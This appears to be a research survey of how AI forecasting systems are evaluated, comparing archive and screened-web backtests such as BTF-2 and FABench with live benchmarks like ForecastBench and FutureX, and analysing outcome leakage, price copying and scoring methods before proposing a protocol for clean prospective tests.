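Most of the evidence that an AI system with search can add information to the market price comes from backtests, so it depends on how well the testers kept later news out of the search. Because date filters let too much of it through, developers have built two kinds of replacement. In an archive backtest, the model searches only pages captured before the as-of date. These pages can't reveal the outcome, but the archive may lack much of what a forecaster could have read at the time. In a screened backtest, the model searches today's web, and a second program checks each page before the model sees it. This method reaches more of the web, but the screener makes mistakes.

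### Collecting pages while the question is open

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive that FutureSearch built for a few hundred questions. When FutureSearch created each question, it also saved tens of thousands of related web pages. After the question resolved, models could research it offline any number of times. Wildman and colleagues report results comparable to those from models forecasting with the live internet on questions that were still open.

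Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, present a second edition, BTF-2, with 1,417 questions. They started with 1,499 questions from October 2025, which Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write, and dropped those with ambiguous rules, doubtful resolutions or answers that somebody could already have known. Each question comes with an average of about 10,100 saved pages. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, such a crawl collects mostly news, along with some datasets, government filings and analysts' reports.

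The as-of date in such a test can't be earlier than the newest page in the crawl. One BTF-2 question is whether the Nigerian university lecturers' union will declare a nationwide strike between 15 October and 31 December 2025. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 read reports of union votes held on 20 October. This is not a leak if the simulated date is after 20 October, but the agent would then have at least five days more news than a crowd price from 15 October reflects. Liptay and colleagues also removed questions that had become misleading because of mismatches between the dates of writing, crawling and resolution.

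### Live rankings of stored pages

The models search these archives with a tool called RetroSearch. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for general web research and found that agents using it performed about as well as agents on the live web. According to FutureSearch, RetroSearch first sends the query to a live service that returns Google's current results. It looks up each result in its database and other archives and drops any page it can't find. A small language model then writes new snippets from the stored text, since Google's own snippets might contain later news.

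The pages are old, but their order comes from a live search and can reflect later events. In the harbour example, RetroSearch could put the April report on the repair contract first because the reopening had made it prominent. A typical BTF-2 agent reads only 5 to 20 pages in full out of some 10,000, so the order largely determines what it reads. FutureSearch lists the choice of results as one way a date-limited Google search leaks, and Wang and colleagues report that the developers of RetroSearch acknowledge the risk in their own tool. Because the search is live, the same query can also return different pages in different months.

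Liptay and colleagues cite their agents' accuracy as support for the method. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131 when it researched the questions with RetroSearch and 0.153 when it worked from summaries that other agents had gathered on the live web. This is weak support, because a leak in the ranking would produce the same advantage. But a large leak should have helped all four models, and the other three scored about the same either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 with RetroSearch and 0.141 with the summaries, GPT-5.4 0.151 and 0.156, and Grok 4.20 0.165 and 0.163. Claude's gain therefore probably came mostly from better research.

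Tao and colleagues saved search results while questions were open, which avoids the ranking problem because the results keep their original order. A model tested on those results can't run its own searches, so the test measures how well it interprets evidence but not how well it searches for it.

### How FABench builds its archive

FABench, which Wang and colleagues at Raven Labs released in October 2026, combines an archive with screened search. All 287 questions have an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Agents wrote 254, and the other 33 come from Polymarket.

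The archive contains about 20.1 million English-language news pages from CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites, all captured between 1 September 2025 and the as-of date. Unlike FutureSearch's crawls, this collection existed independently of the questions, so Wang and colleagues can build a test for any past date it covers without having planned it in advance. For background, they added 684 Wikipedia articles picked to suit the questions, each in its last version before 1 July.

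A keyword method called BM25 ranks the documents in the archive. It scores each document by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to words that are rare across the archive. All the counts come from text captured before the as-of date, so a document's later popularity can't raise its rank. The same query always returns the same results.

### Screening pages without knowing the question

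Many useful pages, such as those of companies and regulators, never appear in a news crawl, so FABench also lets models search the live web. It handles each page in several steps.

1. The tool asks Google for results from before 1 July, then fetches each page as it stands today. It rejects pages from 14 prediction-market domains and replaces Wikipedia articles with their last version before the as-of date.
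2. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the page's address, title, date and text, along with the as-of date. It sees neither the forecasting question nor the answer.
3. The reviewer strips out menus, advertisements, live price displays and boxes of related articles, so that a new headline in the margin doesn't condemn an old article.
4. It judges whether the remaining text could have been public before 1 July. A forecast or plan from June passes, even if it concerns August. If the timing is unclear, the reviewer can run two searches and read three other pages, none of which reach the forecaster.
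5. The tool withholds the whole page if it contains later information or if its timing remains unclear. The forecaster never sees Google's titles, snippets or dates.

When a model uses both sources, half of its search results come from the archive and up to half from the screened web. The tool does not replace withheld pages, and if the model tries to open one, it gets the same error message as for a broken link.

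In the runs with screened search alone, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. An appendix describes these as pages that disclosed later information, so the figure may exclude pages withheld because their timing was unclear. To check the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had the same model reassess 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of them. The second review found later information in only 14 pages that the first had passed.

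That rate is low per page, but models retrieve many pages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also served as one of the forecasters, triggered about 250 reviews per question. At a rate of 14 in 3,087, about one page with later information would pass the screen per question, though most such pages would not reveal the answer. The check also compares a model with itself, so if DeepSeek fails to detect that a timeline reveals an outcome by omission, thinking for longer may not help.

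Wang and colleagues argue that the reviewer can't tilt the evidence towards or away from the outcome because it judges only timing. This is true of the reviewer's own judgement, but withholding pages can still tilt the evidence. A blind reviewer would withhold the port operator's rewritten page just as an informed one would, and the misleading August estimate would still be missing. FABench can restore the old version only if the news crawl captured it, which is unlikely for a port operator's website. FABench's web results also come in Google's current order, so that half of the search has the same ranking problem that Wang and colleagues criticise in BTF-2.

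### Four search settings, eight models

Wang and colleagues ran eight models in four settings. The table gives Brier Index scores (higher is better).

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
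| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

Searching helped every model, and the archive alone produced nearly four fifths of the average gain from using both sources. Since the archive ends at the as-of date, that part of the gain can't come from later news. This shows that a backtest can measure the value of research without using the live web.

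The result may not be stable, though. In an earlier run with 232 questions as of 1 March 2026, the archive lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 54.1 to 52.6. That run used an older version of the tools and allowed at most 20 tool calls per question instead of 100.

Screened web search beat the archive for all eight models, by an average of 0.92 points on the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77). Wang and colleagues treat this lead as an upper limit on what leaks could have contributed. This holds only if a perfectly screened web search would do at least as well as the archive. If it would do worse, leaks could have contributed more than 0.92 points, because they would also have made up for the web's disadvantage.

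The lead was largest on culture, health and technology questions, at 3 to 4 points. Many of these are about whether an announced event will happen on time, such as a drug approval or the release of a model. Wang and colleagues point out that company and regulator pages are the natural source for such questions. But outcomes also appear first on those pages, so a leak would help most on the same questions.

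### Exceptions to FABench's own rules

Wang and colleagues admit that the first release does not fully follow FABench's design. Roughly a quarter of the 254 agent-written questions came from the first round of question writing, when the agents could see some outcomes on the open web. A second agent then checked that each question was still open on 1 July, but it had no web access and belonged to the same model family as the agents it was checking. People also made the final choice of Polymarket questions, which was supposed to be automatic.

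These exceptions matter more for absolute scores and the comparison with the market than for comparisons between search settings, because every setting uses the same questions.

That comparison uses 54 questions, the 33 from Polymarket and 21 others that Wang and colleagues matched to Polymarket contracts. Only two of the 21 have exactly the same rule as their contract. The market price dates from about a minute before the as-of date. Without search, every model trailed the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of the eight models were between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market, and the best three were slightly ahead.

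With so few questions, a lead of 2.7 points could easily be chance, and the markets were not a demanding benchmark. Wang and colleagues set no minimum trading volume, and half of the 33 Polymarket questions drew less than about $10,400 in total bets, including those placed after 1 July. Blocking the market sites also doesn't block news articles that quote the odds, although the prompt told models not to use them.

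Tao and colleagues got a less favorable result for the models on 144 questions. They used evidence saved in September 2026 and removed items that showed the question's own price. The four models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, all worse than the market's 0.176. The study used different and mostly smaller models and chose markets priced between 10% and 90%, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they give little reason to think that models using a clean archive generally match the market.

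### A filter that sees the answer

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, screen live pages with a language model that knows both the question and its answer. The filter drops any page or snippet that carries a date later than the as-of date, or that states or strongly implies the answer. For a football match, for example, it drops a snippet titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester".

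Giving the filter the answer helps it catch giveaways that a blind reviewer might miss, but it can also lead the filter to block honest predictions that turned out to be right. Wang and colleagues point to a case in which it withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter sometimes over-blocks in this way and that it misses some later pages.

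An invented example shows how the filter tilts the evidence. Suppose ten articles from April contain predictions of when a harbour will reopen, six for the end of June or earlier and four for later. A model that uses the share of articles as its forecast would give a 0.60 probability of reopening by the end of June. The harbour reopens in June, and the filter removes three of the six articles that predicted this because they seem to give away the answer. With three articles for and four against, the model forecasts 0.43, and its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.33. If the harbour had stayed shut through June, the filter would have removed two of the other four articles, and the forecast would have wrongly risen to 0.75.

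In both cases the filter hides correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, so an honest forecaster looks worse than it is. But a system tuned in this environment could end up looking better than it is. The balance of the surviving articles depends on the outcome, so the system could learn to bet against the prediction most of them make. That would be a form of outcome leakage, even though no page mentions what happened.

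Chai and colleagues ran five models on 61 past questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark. The filter lowered their scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale, from 48–69 to 23–35. Most of that drop surely comes from blocking leaked answers, but some may come from losing legitimate evidence that the filter also removed. They report that scores under the filter correlate strongly with scores on the live benchmark. This correlation supports using the filter to rank systems, but it doesn't show that the scores are at the right level, because a filter that lowered every system's score by ten points would leave the correlation unchanged.

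A judge that is given the outcome is better suited to auditing a test afterwards, which is how El Lahib and colleagues used theirs, than to deciding what the forecaster may read.

### Replaying the news day by day

Most of these tests have the model forecast from a single past date. *FutureSim* (2026) instead runs a closed environment through 88 simulated days to test how an agent adapts as news arrives. It uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. About 7.12 million are available on the first day, and another 244,000 are added during the simulation, nearly 2,800 a day. The agent can write and run programs, but the environment disables web search and download commands and blocks access to any folder with later articles.

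A frozen archive prevents the agent from looking up an answer on the live web, and no reviewer has to judge individual pages. Two smaller risks remain. *FutureSim* releases each article according to its publication date, whereas FABench uses the date of capture. If a newspaper published a story on 1 March and corrected it before the crawler arrived on 5 March, an agent in *FutureSim* could read the correction up to four days early. The search tool also uses a language model to match articles partly by meaning, and a model trained on recent text might associate a name with what later made it famous. The questions come from news articles, which brings back the problem of choosing events because they happened.

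### What an archive leaves out

A forecaster working on the as-of date could have opened any public page, but an archive contains only the pages that a crawler saved. To estimate how much such gaps hurt forecasts, Tao and colleagues took the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 on the Brier scale and asked a language model that knew the outcomes to identify the fact that would have improved each forecast. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information that the models had not received as to information that they had misread. The ratio is rough, because hindsight makes some facts look more decisive than they were, but some cases are clear. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market put the chance of sales above 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The traders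 had apparently followed sales and streaming data that the searches did not reach.

Four commercial search services returned largely different pages when given the same initial queries on the same day. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score varied by up to 0.043 depending on the service, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models tested on one service's results. A score from an archive therefore depends on both the model and the archive.

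Missing evidence usually makes forecasts worse, but it can also make them look better than they would in practice. One FABench question asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. With the news archive alone, every model put the probability of a launch at 40% or less. Screened web search turned up a possible launch window that had spread on social media, and four models raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%, even though newer official guidance pointed to the end of the year or later. The launch had not happened by then. Anyone searching the web on 1 July could have found the same rumour, so the models limited to the archive avoided a mistake they might well have made in practice.

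Screening requires a similar choice about pages whose dates are unclear. FABench withholds them and so loses some legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues' filter lets them through, and in one case an undated post misled the agent by quoting a price from another day.

### How quickly the question sets expire

No archive can remove outcomes that a model learned in training, so each set of questions works only for models whose training ended early enough. BTF-2's questions resolved by the end of December 2025. By the time they published their paper in April 2026, Liptay and colleagues had found that Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025.

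FutureSearch has released a third edition, BTF-3, with 2,386 questions dated late April or May 2026. Claude Opus 5, which ranks second on it, has a training cutoff of May 2026, so FutureSearch checked it for knowledge of the outcomes. The model correctly answered none of five questions about well-known events in May, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals. Its lead was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, and the sources behind its biggest wins all predated the as-of date.

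These checks make it unlikely that the model clearly remembered many outcomes. They are less informative about partial recall, which can improve forecasts without making them near-certain. FutureSearch also acknowledges that more recent background knowledge may have helped the model search more effectively. This advantage would vary across the leaderboard, where cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026.

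FABench will age in the same way, and Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff of June 2026 is already only a month before the benchmark's as-of date. FABench is easier to renew, because the news crawl continues regardless and screening all the runs cost only about $1,200 in model fees. FutureSearch, by contrast, has to start collecting pages before it knows which models it will want to test. In either case, a new edition brings new questions, so its scores can't be compared directly with the previous edition's.

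A fixed question set also becomes a less reliable test when developers use it repeatedly. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch says it tests each change to its own system on BTF-3, at about $2,000 a run, and acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark this way. Its system leads both BTF-2 and BTF-3, and Liptay and colleagues warn that the lead on BTF-2 may partly reflect such overfitting. FutureSearch treats live tournaments, which other organisations score, as the final test.

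## Live benchmarks compared with backtests, safeguard by safeguard

A live test avoids the leaks that archives and page filters are meant to block, but only if every forecast arrives before the outcome is known. Live benchmarks differ in how strictly they enforce this, which news and prices a system may see, and which humans, if any, it competes with.

### How the live tests run

ForecastBench gives teams 24 hours to answer each fortnightly round of 500 questions. In the round of 28 September 2025, the organisers asked about a swimming record a month ahead, riots in the Philippines three months ahead and an inflation measure a year ahead. According to Bastani and colleagues, the organisers never fill in missed forecasts afterwards or give a model questions that have already resolved. They chose the 50-day wait for new systems because they found that estimating a system's accuracy reliably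 takes about that long. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, so it was due to appear on 20 October.

Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day from Kalshi. An event such as the NBA championship contains several yes-or-no markets, one for each team. Yang and colleagues have the models forecast repeatedly, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the close. For an event that closes in 16 days, the models would forecast 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before the close, and so on down to a minimum gap. A search agent built on GPT-4o gathers the news, and all the models share it. The test therefore measures how well a model weighs evidence rather than how well it searches, and all the scores depend on what GPT-4o happened to find.

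Yang and colleagues also score the market price as a forecaster, called the Market Baseline. They discard forecasts made less than three hours before resolution, since these mostly depend on who has the latest news. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187 (both ±0.006). GPT-5 had seen the price, so it could have matched the market by copying it. Yang and colleagues also calculated that a gambler who bet a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have lost money, getting back about 94 cents per dollar.

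ByteDance and three universities built FutureX, which asks mostly about figures and rankings that websites publish regularly, such as a share's highest price on a given day. *FutureX* (2025) describes the first version, in which the organisers generated about 500 questions a week from 195 websites and gave 25 systems 30 minutes to answer each one. They collected the outcomes automatically. They chose a one-week window because next-day questions would be few and the scores erratic, while longer windows would delay the results. Outside teams can now enter a weekly round, with entries due by Wednesday night, Beijing time.

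FutureX mostly scores answers instead of probabilities. For a number, the score is

max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²),

where Y is the true value, Ŷ the prediction and σ the standard deviation of the figure over the previous seven days. A prediction that misses by half of σ scores 0.75, and one that misses by σ or more scores zero. On single-choice questions, only the chosen option counts. Yang and colleagues object that this cannot distinguish a good forecaster from an overconfident one. If an event has a 60% chance, someone who says 60% and someone who says 100% both pick "yes" and are right equally often, although their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

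Metaculus runs three main bot tournaments a year, each with 300 to 500 questions, and a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions each. It also runs major models itself with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions, according to its *FutureEval*. Tournament bots must work without human help and post their reasoning with each forecast. Their makers must be willing to share the code or a description of it, and to let Metaculus inspect the code.

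In spring 2026, the Pros forecast on a third of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The community forecast is not clearly protected in this way. That season's basic rules mention it only as the standard against which Metaculus judges the bots. Most questions come from the site's regular feed, where people forecast too, so a bot that searches may be able to find the community forecast. A bot that copied it would do only as well against the Pros as the community does.

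In MarketNightly, the live test that Alur and colleagues ran in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster scored slightly better than the market, after trailing it in the large backtest on liquid markets. If leaks had greatly inflated the backtest results, we would expect the system to do worse against the market live than in the backtest. But the live result is weak evidence because it covers only 64 markets that closed within days. Recent news helps with such short-range questions. Without search, the system's live score was 3.6 times as high, which would put it near 0.36, far worse than always answering 50%.

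### The safeguards side by side

Autocast is the oldest of the backtests. Andy Zou and colleagues published it in 2022 with a collection of dated news articles. *FutureX* counts 6,707 Autocast questions from three forecasting platforms. The dated articles still keep later news out of the search, but any recent model has been trained on text from the years when most of the questions resolved.

| Benchmark | Outcome unknown when forecast | Rule on training cutoffs | Rule on search | Rule on prices | Human comparator | Leak that remains |
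|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (live) | Yes | Not needed | Allowed on the tournament board, not on the baseline board | Freeze value given on the tournament board only | Superforecasters and the public, from 2024 | News and newer prices on the day of submission |
| Prophet Arena (live) | Yes, except perhaps for markets decided early | Not needed | Same news for every model | Shown to every model | Kalshi price | Copied prices |
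| FutureX (live) | Mostly | Not needed | Allowed | Not withheld | Financial analysts, in a side study | Answers published before the deadline |
| Metaculus tournaments (live) | Yes | Not needed | Allowed | Pros' forecasts hidden, community forecast perhaps findable | Community and Pros | Copied community forecasts |
| MarketNightly (live) | Yes | Not needed | Allowed, largest market sites blocked | Withheld | Market price | Odds in news stories and on smaller markets |
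| Autocast | Mostly no | Suited to models of 2022 | Dated news collection | Past crowd forecasts included in the data | Platform crowds | Outcomes that newer models have memorised |
| Daily Oracle | No | Scores compared before and after the cutoff | None, or articles up to a set date | No matching prices | None | Clues in the questions' wording |
| BTF-2 | No | Questions later than the first models' cutoffs | Archive, ranked by a live search | Questions written by agents, mostly without a market | None | Later events affecting the ranking |
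| Agentic Time Machine | No | Filter cannot remove memorised outcomes | Live web, filtered by a model that knows the answer | Later prices filtered out | None | Pages the filter misses, and the balance of those it keeps |
| FutureSim | No | Questions later than the cutoffs | Dated archive, web search disabled | None supplied | None | Corrected articles, and questions taken from the news |
| FABench | No | As-of date later than the cutoffs | Archive and screened web | Market sites blocked | Polymarket price, on 54 questions | Pages the screen misses, and questions kept because they resolved early |

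The remaining leaks in the backtests mostly involve the outcome itself, while the live tests mostly have problems with timing and crowd prices. These problems are smaller on a typical question, but an answer published before the deadline is as damaging as any leak in a backtest.

Nearly all of these tests have a weak human comparison. Only ForecastBench and Metaculus compare AI systems with people chosen for their forecasting record, and only Metaculus has recent forecasts from such people on the same questions. A market price is easier to obtain and dates from the time of the AI forecast, but the system may have read it.

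Few studies have checked whether a backtest and a live test give the same result for the same systems. Chai and colleagues report a match between their filtered search and FutureX, but the live scores come from a single weekly round in May 2026.

### Answers that come out before the deadline

A question can stay officially open after its answer is public. The harbour in the running example reopens on 12 June. Suppose the platform hosting the question doesn't declare the answer until 16 June, and a live round has its deadline on 14 June. An agent that searches on 14 June will read that ships are docking again, and the benchmark will score its answer as a highly accurate forecast because the question is still officially open.

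FutureX's organisers publish each week's questions on a page called *Futurex Online*. In the round of 19 August 2026, teams could submit until midnight, Beijing time, and the events were supposed to end after that. But 13 of the 80 questions had earlier end times, one of them by only a second. The question on British inflation for July had an end time of 14:05, almost ten hours before the deadline, and the one on the technology company Keysight's quarterly revenue had an end time of 08:05. An agent that ran in the evening could have looked up both answers.

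These questions matter more than their number suggests. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) gives the weights that FutureX used in March 2026. The four difficulty levels counted for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the score, with the hardest level counting most. The 13 questions include three of the 20 at level 1, two of 17 at level 2, three of 21 at level 3 and five of 22 at level 4. If the organisers scored all of them with the same weights, they were worth

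0.10 × 3/20 + 0.20 × 2/17 + 0.30 × 3/21 + 0.40 × 5/22 ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points out of 100. An agent that would normally earn a fifth of those points could gain nearly 14 by submitting late. The organisers may have dropped the questions before scoring, as their own rule on end times would require.

Some answers are nearly public long before the end time. One question in the same round asked for the final figure for euro-area inflation in July. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes a first estimate around the end of the month, and the final figure usually matches it or differs by a tenth of a point. A system that found the first estimate would need hardly any skill to answer. Using that estimate is legitimate, unlike using a result published before the deadline, but such questions are a weak test of forecasting ability.

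Events with several markets have a similar problem. One of Prophet Arena's examples is which people Donald Trump will officially meet in 2025, with a separate market for each person. If Trump meets one of them in February, that answer is public for the rest of the year. Yang and colleagues treat an event as resolved when its last market settles, so discarding forecasts from the final three hours would not remove one made in June about the February meeting. That forecast would still count unless the benchmark had already dropped the market.

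Even before the answer is known, entrants who submit later have access to more news. In 2025 the FutureX organisers reduced this advantage by running every model on the same daily schedule. They warned that a delayed run would make comparisons unfair because the information on the web changes every day. Open submission restores the advantage, since one team may run its agent as soon as the questions appear and another an hour before the deadline. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* describes Milkyway, a system that revisits unresolved questions as new evidence appears. Its developers used matched schedules to measure the benefit of revisiting separately. If a leaderboard records only the final answer, readers cannot distinguish that benefit from better judgement.

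### Prices and prompts behind a submission

A live deadline does not stop a system from fetching the crowd price just before it submits. On ForecastBench in August 2026, a system that copied the freeze value would have gained 1.33 points on market questions by copying that later price instead. Bastani and colleagues point out that the difference between the baseline and tournament boards will become less clear if capable models start fetching prices unprompted.

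FutureX is less exposed to market prices because few of its questions come from prediction markets. In one week of July 2025, the organisers kept only 36 of 193 market questions, alongside 498 from other sources, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The scoring makes copying particularly easy on the market questions that remain, however, because an agent only has to choose the most likely option. It can get the full benefit of the price by picking the market's favourite, even if the price is a few days old.

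Readers can judge how much a system relied on prices only if they know what it was given. ForecastBench's outside teams do not publish their prompts. Metaculus does better, mainly because it has the right to inspect the code.

Poor disclosure is also common in published research. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Without that description, readers cannot tell whether a higher score came from a better model, more searching or a crowd price in the prompt. None of the eight papers about agents reported what the agents cost to run. Xu and colleagues therefore decline to combine results from different papers into one ranking.

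### Scores from different dates

The superforecasters' ForecastBench score on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts date from July 2024. The cause is C, the crowd price's average squared error over the whole pool of resolved questions, which rose from about 0.0561 to 0.0769 as new questions resolved. Solving the market-score formula for the superforecasters' edge over the price gives C − (1 − score/100)²:

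April: 0.0561 − (1 − 0.803)² = 0.0173

August: 0.0769 − (1 − 0.756)² = 0.0174

The difference is only rounding. The superforecasters were exactly as far ahead of the crowd as before, and the whole drop came from questions they had never seen.

All entries on the board share the same C, so it doesn't affect their order on a given day, but comparing scores from two dates can be badly misleading. A score of 75.8 left the best AI system 4.5 points behind the superforecasters in April but would have put a system ahead of them in August. The size of a lead also changes, because the square root enlarges differences when errors are small. The superforecasters' edge over copying the price was worth 4.0 points in April but only 3.3 in August.

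For questions about data series there is no crowd price to measure difficulty. Bastani and colleagues instead use a statistical model with two sets of unknowns, which treats each Brier score as

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

The method compares forecasters who answered different questions by using other forecasters whose questions overlap with theirs. GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depends entirely on other models. For example, if the superforecasters beat model M by 0.05 in 2024 and a new system beats M by 0.04 in 2025, the method puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the new system.

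That conclusion assumes that M was equally good in both years. A model without search knows less about current events as its training text ages. If this had worsened M's score by 0.02, the new system would have beaten the M of 2024 by only 0.02, and the superforecasters' true lead would be 0.03. Anyone using the method would then mistake M's decline for harder questions and overrate the newer system. The error may be small, because ForecastBench's prompts include the current value of each data series, which partly makes up for old training text.

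FutureX avoids comparing raw scores from different weeks. Chai and colleagues, who entered four consecutive rounds in April and May 2026, found that scores varied visibly from week to week as the questions changed. For its overall ranking, FutureX fits a Bradley–Terry model to the most recent eight weeks and requires each system to have taken part in at least three. The model gives each system a strength s and sets the probability that system i beats system j at

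s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A system with three times another's strength should beat it in three contests out of four. A week of hard questions lowers every system's score but may not change which systems beat which, so the ranking is less sensitive to the choice of questions than an average score. The ranking still relies on shared opponents to compare systems that never competed directly, and it doesn't show how large a lead is.

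Systems can also answer different questions in the same week. A FutureX system that misses a question cannot answer it later, and the organisers score it on the rest. Their simulations suggest that this adds little noise even when a fifth of the answers are missing. But the simulations removed answers at random, whereas some models refuse to predict certain events. If a model skips mostly hard questions, its average will look better than it should.

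A raw Brier score also depends partly on how long before resolution a system made its forecasts. On Prophet Arena, all the forecasters became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market did better close to resolution. Yang and colleagues recommend reading a system's score alongside the market's score from the same moment.

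Results reported for a benchmark may not come from its leaderboard. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.151 for its system on ForecastBench, better than GPT-5.5's 0.184. That score isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.081 on the official leaderboard in October 2025. The official figure is adjusted for difficulty and gives market and data-series questions equal weight, while the 0.151 is an unadjusted average over 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026. The two scores therefore can't show whether the system or the superforecasters are better, or by how much.

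## What a clean prospective test requires

Asking about future events rules out most outcome leakage, but late submissions, outdated prices and undisclosed prompts can still distort a live test. Organisers can prevent most of these problems by settling the details before anyone forecasts.

### The protocol, step by step

1. Write a rule for sampling questions and apply it before any outcome exists, so that a question's presence in the test can't give away its answer. The rule should also fix the scoring date, so that nobody ranks systems on the questions that happened to resolve early.
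2. Freeze the system and give it a version number. The frozen version covers the model's weights, the system prompt, the search tools, the number of runs it averages and any final adjustment to the probabilities. Otherwise the provider may replace the model halfway through, or the developers may tune the system after seeing early results. A changed system starts again as a new entry.
3. Timestamp every forecast in a way the entrant can't alter, and close each question before its answer could be public. This prevents late and rewritten forecasts.
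4. Save every page and search snippet the system receives, with the time. The log shows whether the system found an answer that came out early, or a price it was not supposed to see.
5. Record the crowd price at the moment of each forecast. Comparison with an older price credits the system for news the traders didn't have yet, and comparison with a later price does the opposite.

Entrants need not rely on the organisers to prove when forecasts were made. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a live benchmark on Polymarket questions. Each entrant combines its forecasts with a secret random number and converts them into a short code called a hash. The entrant posts the hash on a public blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts and the secret number afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the forecasts were not altered. The secret number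 is needed because a rival could otherwise uncover a forecast on a single market by trying all 10,001 permitted values.

The hash proves that a forecast existed at a given time, but not that the answer was still unknown then. It also doesn't stop a developer from entering under many addresses and later advertising the best one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov allow each address one entry per round, which is little protection when any address can register. Organisers also need to penalise entrants who don't reveal their forecasts, or entrants could withhold those that later news has made look wrong.

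The benchmark records the market price at the deadline. Its own agent forecasts in the ten minutes before the deadline, so its forecast and the market price are from nearly the same time. But an entrant who submits a day early competes against traders who have had an extra day of news.

### Four arms

Testers can run the same system with search on or off and with the price shown or withheld, as Alur and colleagues did in their backtest of 76 questions. This gives four arms, each with its own Brier score (lower is better).

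| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | A | B |
| Search on | C | D |

Each difference between arms answers a separate question.

| Contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A − C | The value of search to a system without the price |
| B − D | The value of search to a system that already has the price |
| A − B | The value of the price to a model that can't do research |
| C − D | The value of the price on top of research |
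| (A − C) − (B − D) | How far the price replaces search |
| Score of the price alone − D | Whether the full system beats the price |

All four arms should answer the same questions at the same time, with the same number of runs. On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues found that the average of ten runs scored 0.1140 and a single run picked at random scored 0.1182, so an arm with more runs would have an unfair advantage. It also helps to run one arm twice, to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples of the same model.

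The test arms that withhold the crowd price are only useful if the system had no access to a price elsewhere. News stories can still quote the odds when market websites are blocked, so the tester should have a second model check every saved page and snippet for a stated probability of the event. Adding some pages known to quote odds shows how often the second model misses them. The simplest protection against prices learned in training is to use markets that opened after the forecasting model's release.

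In a live test, the tester can run this check the same day and, if a price got through, block the page and rerun all four arms before the question closes. Dropping the question instead would skew the sample, since newspapers probably quote odds mostly for prominent events.

### Whether to withhold the price

Paleka and colleagues propose showing the system the crowd price and scoring its edge over that price. They argue that human forecasters can also see the crowd's forecast and have an incentive to beat it. This removes the need to keep the price from the system, since a system that copies it has an edge of zero. It also resembles how an investor would use the system.

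The argument for withholding the market price from the system is that a visible price can hide differences in ability that matter where no market exists, as Alur and colleagues warn. A company worried about its supplier, for example, could not tell from an edge of zero over the market whether the system is a skilled forecaster that agrees with the market or a program that copies the price.

Even a well-policed withheld arm is an imperfect guide to that company's problem, because questions with a market tend to concern events that many people follow and write about. Research is therefore probably easier than it would be for an obscure supplier. Testers who care about such uses should add questions that never had a market. For market questions, the four-arm design lets testers both show and withhold the price. It costs up to four times as much to run but takes no longer, because the arms share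 the same questions.

### Comparing systems with people

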